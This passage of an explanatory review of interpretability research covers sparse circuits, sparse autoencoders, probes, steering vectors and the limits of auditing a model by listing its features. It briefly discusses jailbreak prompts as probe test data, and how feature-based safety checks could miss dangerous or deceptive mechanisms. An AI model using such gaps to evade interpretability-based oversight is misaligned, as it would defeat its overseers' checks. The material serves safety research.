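The most serious failure was on new inputs. In sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned using only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also get the right pronoun by choosing the gender opposite to the second name. On sentences with two names of the same gender, the original model was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong. They used this shortcut, which the original model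 could not have been using.

Drori set deleted nodes to zero, and he thinks that using averages, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful circuits. He blames the pruning algorithm and leaves open whether weight-sparse training is worthwhile. In the comments, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggested testing circuits against the most damaging deletions instead, as Bushnaq and colleagues did with their six-piece pronoun circuit.

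#### One weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual MLP weights without pruning. They deleted one nonzero weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a short rule for when the weight mattered.

To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.010. Restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.002, so the rule recovers 80% of the effect. Restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.008, which recovers 20%. To pass, a rule had to recover at least 75% in the first test and at most 25% in the second, apply to no more than half of the text, and still work on text not used to write it.

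| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 15% |
| Sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

The two story models make the most useful comparison because they share an architecture and training data. Sparsity made more of the surviving weights understandable without a pruning algorithm. Still, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in these models had no short, reliable description. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what the weight contributes.

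### Sparse activations and SoLU

One can also limit how many neurons are active at once instead of how many weights there are. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function in a transformer's MLP layers with one they called SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and gives larger numbers much larger shares. SoLU leaves a single strong activation almost unchanged, turning (4, 0, 0, 0) into (3.79, 0, 0, 0). But it shrinks weak activity spread over several neurons, turning (1, 1, 0, 0) into (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). This should encourage the network to give each feature its own neuron.

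In blinded tests, significantly more of the neurons in SoLU models seemed to have an understandable meaning than in ordinary models, and the SoLU models performed almost as well. SoLU on its own had hurt performance, but adding a normalisation step after it fixed this. SoLU shrinks (1, 1, 0, 0) to (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), and normalisation turns both into (1, 1, −1, −1), so later layers can still read a feature that is spread over two neurons.

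According to *Softmax Linear Units*, SoLU may make some features easier to read by "hiding" others. A researcher who looked only at the SoLU activations could easily miss the hidden, spread-out features and believe they had found them all. The recovery in performance is some evidence that the network needs superposition and still uses it.

#### A hard limit on active neurons

A stricter design removes weak activity entirely. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small models on children's stories. Their main model kept only the eight most active of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 neurons and then used them to predict which new texts would activate each one. Its predictions were 87% accurate for the sparse model, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 67% for a dense model of the same width.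 Guessing would give 50%.

The sparse model needed eight times as many MLP neurons as the dense model to reach the same loss. However, a formula fitted to 35 models implies that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight requires only about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss the same.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse ones. So a sparse layer and a dense one can do nearly the same job, and the mixing came from fitting that job into fewer neurons.

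But the limit applies only to the MLP neurons. Each layer's 8,192 neurons write to a residual stream with 256 dimensions, so their output directions can't all be perpendicular. Superposition will remain in the stream even if every neuron has one clear meaning.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models already use a form of sparsity for efficiency. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces an MLP layer with many separate ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

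*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) added experts to the toy model of superposition. Features that the router sends to different experts cannot interfere with each other. In one comparison, a dense model with six dimensions represented ten of 20 features, while a model with three two-dimensional experts represented eight. With 100 features and 20 dimensions in total, the dense model represented the most features per dimension, and this number fell steadily as the dimensions were divided among more experts. The change from dropping a feature to storing it also became gradual, whereas it was sharp in the dense model.

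Part of this improvement came from storing fewer features. The dense model used superposition to fit in more, and its reconstruction loss was consistently lower, although the gap shrank as the number of experts grew. Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean that features overlap less, which doesn't guarantee that single neurons are readable.

For *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), researchers trained probes to detect concepts in real MoE language models from a limited number of neurons. In the experts, a probe using one neuron often did nearly as well as a probe using many, while probes on dense models needed more neurons. This is encouraging, but it shows only that some neuron tracks the chosen concept in the test data. That neuron might also respond to things the data didn't include, and Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found MoE units to be polysemantic.

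### From readable models to the models people use

In these experiments, constraints removed some entanglement, but usually not all of it. Gao and colleagues found that concepts in their more complex circuits were still spread across several nodes that also had other functions. They suggest that a little superposition may be useful to the network, or that their models were too narrow. They also gave the models a dense table of which token tends to follow which, so that the sparse weights did not need to store these frequencies. This moves part of the models' knowledge out of the circuits, though the table is easy to understand.

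A harder problem is that a model trained to be readable is not the same model as the ordinary one it stands in for. Networks that behave alike can differ greatly inside, as the Clock and Pizza networks and the two skull networks showed. There is some evidence that sparse and dense language models are alike, since they predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models with different seeds do, and share the weakness with long nested lists. But models can make the same errors through different mechanisms.

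To try to connect sparse and dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with *bridges* to an existing dense one. The bridges translate activations between the two models before each attention and MLP layer. Training rewarded accurate translation and required hybrid runs, which begin in one model and finish in the other, to produce the dense model's output.

The researchers then gave the models code with a double quotation mark, set the sparse model's quote-type channel to its single-quote value, and translated this change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. In a second test, they made a line with "return True" look like one with "while True", which should end in a colon. The probability of a colon also rose, but less steeply.

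So some of the sparse model's channels correspond to directions that influence the dense model. The tests don't show that the dense model computes or uses those directions through the same circuit. Each bridge also works like a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's channels, so it could have similar faults.

Gao and colleagues expect weight-sparse models never to be as efficient as dense ones, which makes a readable frontier model of this kind impractical. They propose building sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3 and looking for the same circuit patterns in larger dense models. Another option is to train a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of important inputs, such as those involving deception. This would take much less compute, but the sparse model would have to keep matching the dense one on unfamiliar inputs, where many of Drori's circuits stopped behaving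 like the original model.

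## Which methods find which features, and when none can

| Kind of structure | Suitable methods | How the usual methods fail | What a successful test looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse directions | Probes for known concepts, sparse autoencoders for unknown ones | Probes pick up correlated properties; autoencoders split features and miss rare ones | The direction detects the concept in unfamiliar inputs, and changing it has the predicted effect |
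| Compositional codes | Probes for each part, comparisons between tokens | Autoencoders list whole combinations instead of parts | A probe for one part works on new combinations, and swapping that part leaves the others alone |
| Manifolds | Average activations for successive values, groups of latents that are active together | Latents cut the curve into overlapping pieces | Points between the known values have the right intermediate meaning |
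| Nonlinear codes | Decoders built for one specific code | Linear probes miss the information; very flexible probes may compute it themselves | Edits based on the code work where linear edits fail |
| Circuits in weights | Parameter decomposition, transcoders, direct study of the weights | Pruning can build a circuit that the network doesn't use | The circuit survives the most damaging deletions and predicts mistakes on new inputs |

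The right method also depends on the purpose. Suppose a company wants its language model to refuse to help with crimes. The company already knows which concept to look for, so it can train a probe on labelled requests. If it wants to know what else the model represents about its users, it needs a method that works without labels, such as an SAE. Neither method explains how the model detects criminal intent, so the company would have to trace a circuit, replace layers with transcoders or decompose the weights to find out. To make the model refuse more often, it could add a steering vector. A method's success at one of these tasks is weak evidence that it will succeed at another.

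### The shape that each dictionary assumes

An SAE's design assumes something about how the network arranges its concepts. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out what three common designs assume by looking at each latent's receptive field, the set of activation vectors that make it active. A latent can specialise in a concept only if its receptive field can take the shape of the region where that concept occurs.

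A latent in a ReLU autoencoder is active when *w*·*x* + *b* is positive, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true of JumpReLU, a variant that outputs zero unless *w*·*x* + *b* exceeds a learned threshold. Both designs therefore work best when a flat boundary separates each concept from all the others.

A TopK autoencoder keeps only the *k* largest readings. If we ignore the encoder's constants, doubling an activation vector doubles every reading, so the same *k* remain the largest. TopK therefore separates concepts mainly by angle rather than length. It also uses the same number of latents for every input, whether the concept varies in two dimensions or fifty.

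Suppose three concepts lie in the same direction, at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. A ReLU latent's activation can't both rise and fall along this line, so a latent that is active for the second concept is also active for the first or the third. A TopK autoencoder without bias terms would use the same latents for all three.

To show that a different assumption gives different results, Hindupur and colleagues designed an autoencoder called SpaDE, in which each latent has a prototype pᵢ, a point in activation space. The latents' activations depend on the squared distances to these points:

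f = sparsemax(−λd), where dᵢ = ‖x − pᵢ‖²

Sparsemax replaces a list of numbers with the nearest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. If the prototypes are at 1, 2 and 3 and λ = 1, a point at 2 activates only the middle latent. A point at 1.5 activates the first two latents, at 0.5 each. So the number of active latents can vary from input to input.

The researchers first tested the designs on artificial two-dimensional clusters, some closer to the origin than others. They scored latents by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but no more than 0.5 on one that it couldn't. TopK did somewhat poorly on both, while SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both.

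Another test used five clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k* was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. A single value of *k* was therefore too small for some clusters or larger than necessary for others. The other designs adjusted the number of active latents to the cluster, at least partly.

SpaDE also had the most specialised latents in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar and in DINOv2, an image model. But each word in that grammar has only one part of speech, and each image had only one class. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on mutually exclusive concepts. Language models usually have many features active at once, so a method based on distances might need a separate prototype for each common combination.

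Bhalla and colleagues describe a choice between treating concepts as directions and treating them as points. An ordinary SAE adds up positive multiples of directions, so its reconstructions can be any length. A dictionary of points takes weighted averages, so its reconstructions stay in the region between the points. This suits a concept that varies in kind. For example, twelve evenly spaced points can reproduce a circle of radius 1 quite well, since the average of two neighbours is still 0.97 from the centre. But they can't reproduce the same circle at twice the size. A dictionary of directions can, by doubling its activations, so it is better suited to a concept that varies in strength.

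It is unclear how often real networks need receptive fields as flexible as SpaDE's. Hindupur and colleagues cite onion codes and weekday circles as evidence that flat boundaries aren't enough. Onion codes are a good example, but weekday circles are weaker evidence because a linear probe can pick out each weekday. Researchers also need to know something about the geometry before they can choose the tool that is supposed to reveal it. Training several designs on the same activations and comparing the results is probably the best available check.

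### SAEs against probes

When researchers have labels for a concept, they can compare SAEs with ordinary probes by building a probe from a few SAE latents that together predict the labels. The latents contain no extra information, because the SAE computes them from the same activation vector that an ordinary probe uses. But a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents might generalise better, because it might be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

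In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Some of the prompts contained jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers kept new kinds of jailbreak for the final test to see whether the probes would generalise. The SAE probes did worse than ordinary linear probes, which were nearly perfect and took little compute. Partly because of this result, the team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority for the time being.

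In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared SAE probes with logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe, on a range of datasets. On average, the SAE probes did worse in every condition tested. They did better on some individual datasets, so the researchers tried using both kinds of probe together, but found no combination that consistently beat a combination of ordinary methods alone. SAEs also seemed good at revealing misleading correlations and poor-quality datasets, but simple alternatives gave similar results.

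The two studies share at least two authors, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, so they aren't fully independent. Still, earlier studies in which SAEs succeeded were less systematic. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* lists several, including one that used SAE latents to remove bias from a classifier and another that used them to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). Each examined a single case, and some had weaker comparisons than others. Deleting gendered words from the text also worked well on the bias task.

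The main reply is that SAEs are for discovering features, not for detecting concepts that someone has already labelled. A comment on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* makes this point, although the commenter still considers the results bad news for practical uses. SAEs might faithfully capture the concepts the model uses but miss the ones people want to detect. The commenter also objects to using one layer for every task, since a concept might correspond to a few latents in some other layer. An unsuitable layer would hurt a probe limited to a few latents more than one that can use the whole vector.

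*Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* says it is reasonable to keep working on more ambitious versions of SAEs, but that this is different from believing current SAEs are great.

The argument from discovery is good, but discovery is harder to measure because there are no labels to score against. A convincing success would be a case where a dictionary led researchers to something they didn't expect, which they then confirmed by other means. The study of line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku comes close, since a dictionary led the researchers to the curve that represents character counts.

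### When steering vectors fail

Steering requires more than detecting a concept, because the same change has to work on many different inputs. The usual way to build a steering vector is to take pairs of examples, one that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't, and average the differences between their activations:

s = average of (a⁺ − a⁻)

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this method in Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. Each set concerned one trait, such as preferring ten dollars now to a hundred next week. Braun computed a steering vector from 250 questions in each set, tried it on 500 others, and measured how much it changed the gap between the model's scores for the two answers.

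On average, steering moved the model towards the intended answer, but for roughly a third of the questions it moved the model away from it. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across the question sets.

Steering worked best for sets whose training pairs had differences pointing in similar directions. Suppose two pairs give the differences (1, 3) and (1, −3). The steering vector is their average, (1, 0), which keeps only the small part they have in common. It has a length of 1, compared with 3.16 for each difference, and points about 72° away from both.

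In Braun's data, the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable sets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If the differences within a set all have similar lengths, these ratios correspond to typical angles of about 60° and more than 75° between the individual differences and the steering vector. So even in the most steerable sets, the steering vector only roughly approximates the individual differences.

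Steering also worked better when the two groups of activations were well separated along the steering direction. Braun measured the distance between the groups' averages relative to the spread within each group:

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(var⁺ + var⁻))

When the groups overlap heavily, a fixed shift that would carry one activation across to the other side leaves another well short.

Better training examples did not solve the problem. Braun tried seven ways of writing the prompts, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors for the same trait ranged from almost perpendicular (cosine similarity 0.07) to quite similar (0.86). No prompt style was consistently better, and datasets that were hard to steer with one style tended to be hard with the others.

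Braun concludes that a single direction cannot approximate how the model represents some behaviours, so steering them would take a more flexible change to the activations. That is plausible, but the evidence is correlational and comes from one model. The model might also represent the questions in a set less similarly than the people who grouped them expected. In that case, there would be no single representation of the trait for any method to steer.

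Even in a set that resisted steering, Braun found that a trained linear classifier completely separated the two groups of activations. This doesn't show that the model represents the trait clearly, because the classifier had only 1,000 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and Braun measured the separation on the same points used for training. With so many dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups of that size, even if the labels are random.

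### Very rare features

An SAE can also miss a feature because the feature rarely occurs, as Olah argued in 2024 in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. His team had trained a dictionary that resolved about 13 million features of a Claude model, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. But the model also stored information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, and each place has its own feature, then the full number of features is at least a hundred times larger. Olah suggested that memorised passages might add many more.

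He called these features the "dark matter" of neural networks and compared dictionary learning to a telescope that shows only the brighter stars. A feature active on one token in a billion would appear only about ten times in ten billion tokens of training text, and leaving it out would have almost no effect on the autoencoder's average error. Unless dictionary learning becomes far more efficient, features below some frequency may be impossible to find.

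The estimate assumes every place the model knows has its own feature. But a model could represent a coffee shop by combining features for the city, the type of business and parts of the name. It could also store the address in its weights, so the only direction involved is the one for the street in the answer. A model could therefore know a hundred times as many facts without having a hundred times as many directions. The argument is stronger for things a model treats as units, but nobody knows how many of those there are.

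Olah considers each of these features less important because it is rare. That is reasonable for explaining ordinary behaviour, but less reassuring for safety, since a model might respond dangerously to a phrase that almost never occurs.

### What is in the reconstruction error

Researchers can't list the features that an SAE has missed, but they can study the error it leaves behind. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of this error one could predict from the original activation vector. They wrote the activation vector as

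x = SAE(x) + Bx + remainder

where the matrix B gives the best linear prediction of the error.

A missing feature can produce error that is linearly predictable from the activations *x*. Suppose the activations consist of two perpendicular features and the autoencoder has learned only one. The error is then the other feature's contribution, which a matrix can extract from *x* exactly. But if the errors depend on which latents are active together, no single matrix will predict them all.

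One study used published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. It fitted predictions of the SAEs' errors on 150,000 activation vectors and tested them on another 97,000. Depending on the SAE, a linear prediction explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vectors. Predictions of the error's size explained 70% to 95% of its variance. Large SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as small ones.

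In the middle layers, larger dictionaries with about the same number of active latents had less linearly predictable error, but the rest of the error stayed roughly constant. If the trend continues, even an enormous dictionary of this kind would leave some error.

The remainder also seems to contain fewer undiscovered features. New SAEs trained on it reconstructed their input less well and found less interpretable latents than SAEs trained on the predictable part. The remainder still matters to the language model, because both parts damaged its predictions in proportion to their size.

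Engels and colleagues then tried to reduce the remainder. Choosing the active latents more carefully barely helped. Using the outputs of SAEs from earlier in the network helped more, so some of the remainder is related to structure that those SAEs can capture.

"Nonlinear" here describes only how the error depends on the activation vector. An imperfect encoder can produce nonlinear errors even when the features are linear, so the remainder need not consist of nonlinear codes. Curved features and onion codes might also contribute, but these experiments can't show how much.

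### Making a model safe by listing its features

The failures of SAEs matter most for the proposal to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous. The proposal depends on several assumptions, and different kinds of structure threaten each one:

1. *Everything dangerous has a feature in the activations.* Tacit knowledge breaks this assumption, because a harmful goal could exist only as a set of habits.
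2. *The search finds every feature.* SAEs miss very rare features, and some of their error doesn't shrink as dictionaries grow. They can also overlook the inner layers of an onion code.
3. *Each entry has one fixed meaning.* The context-binding latents in Gemma seem to break this assumption, and a curve has no natural set of entries at all.
4. *If an entry is inactive, the concept is absent.* This fails when a concept is split among several latents, as often happens with manifolds.
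5. *Checking the entries one at a time is enough.* Compositional codes break this assumption, because two harmless parts can form a dangerous combination. A list of 10,000 parts has about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples.

The fourth assumption involves the difference between specificity and sensitivity. Researchers usually look at the texts that activate a latent and check whether the concept is present, which measures specificity. For safety, they also need to know sensitivity, which is how often the latent is active when the concept is present. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Turner, Jermyn and Batson tried to measure sensitivity by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how relevant four concepts were to 160,000 short texts. Even this many texts didn't provide enough examples of one concept, the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers also found some evidence that several latents together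 cover a broad topic, in which case checking one of them isn't enough.

Larger dictionaries and better labels could help with the second and fourth assumptions. They would not help with tacit goals, and larger dictionaries would increase the number of combinations. So even if someone could produce a complete list of directions, it would not be enough to show that a model is safe.

An incomplete list of features can still be useful. If researchers find a mechanism for deceiving users and confirm it with interventions, that finding is useful even if they understand little else about the model. A probe that detects harmful requests can be valuable without any list.

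A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing some dangerous mechanism, and a search would detect 70% of such mechanisms. Finding nothing lowers the chance to about 3%. If the search would detect only 20% of them, the chance falls only to about 8%. Nobody knows the detection rate for current methods. Researchers could estimate it by planting known mechanisms in models and counting how many a search finds, although planted mechanisms may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training.

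### Putting a limit on what is left out

Researchers could try to prove that whatever they have left out can't matter much, instead of trying to name everything. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose doing this with ideas from renormalisation. Physicists use renormalisation to replace a detailed description of a system with a coarser one that makes the same large-scale predictions. For example, they can describe how a magnet behaves as a whole by grouping neighbouring atoms into blocks instead of tracking each atom.

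For a neural network, the procedure would start with a set of features, a way of ordering them from coarse to fine, and some measurable behaviour *X* that matters for safety. It would then discard the fine details and give a limit on their influence. In simplified form, the researchers want a guarantee that

|X(h + δ) − X(h)| ≤ ε

where *h* is the network's internal state, δ is any permitted change to the discarded details, and ε is the largest acceptable effect on the behaviour.

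Such a limit would have to cover the details together, because ruling them out one by one could miss their combined effect. Suppose a description leaves out 1,000 features, each of which can change a score by at most 0.001. If their effects are in random directions, the total change will typically be about 0.03, but if they all push the same way, it can reach 1. A worst-case guarantee has to cover this second possibility, which ordinary tests rarely show.

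This approach doesn't depend on finding one true list of features. When a larger SAE splits a latent for scientists into latents for Einstein and Turing, Greenspan and colleagues think both dictionaries could be valid descriptions at different levels of detail, whereas researchers usually ask which one is right. The approach also allows coarse descriptions of weights, tokens or training data, so in principle it could include mechanisms that a list of directions misses.

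So far it is a research agenda. The researchers want to build a toy model, to serve the same purpose as the toy model of superposition did for SAEs, and then a general tool for real networks. Existing methods are far from providing the guarantee. Even Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition of a small language model failed under a longer search for damaging deletions.

Greenspan and colleagues list several ways their approach could fail. Researchers might order the features along the wrong scale, discard too much, or choose a measure of relevance that doesn't match the computation. A feature could also be what physicists call dangerously irrelevant, meaning that it looks negligible in the coarse description but still has a decisive effect on behaviour. The guarantee would also cover only the behaviours that someone had thought to measure.

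Not every system has a coarse description that captures its large-scale behaviour without the fine details. Physicists can prove that some systems have one and find by experiment that others do, but neural networks may have one only under restricted conditions. Greenspan and colleagues accept that worst-case guarantees could be impossible for some networks.
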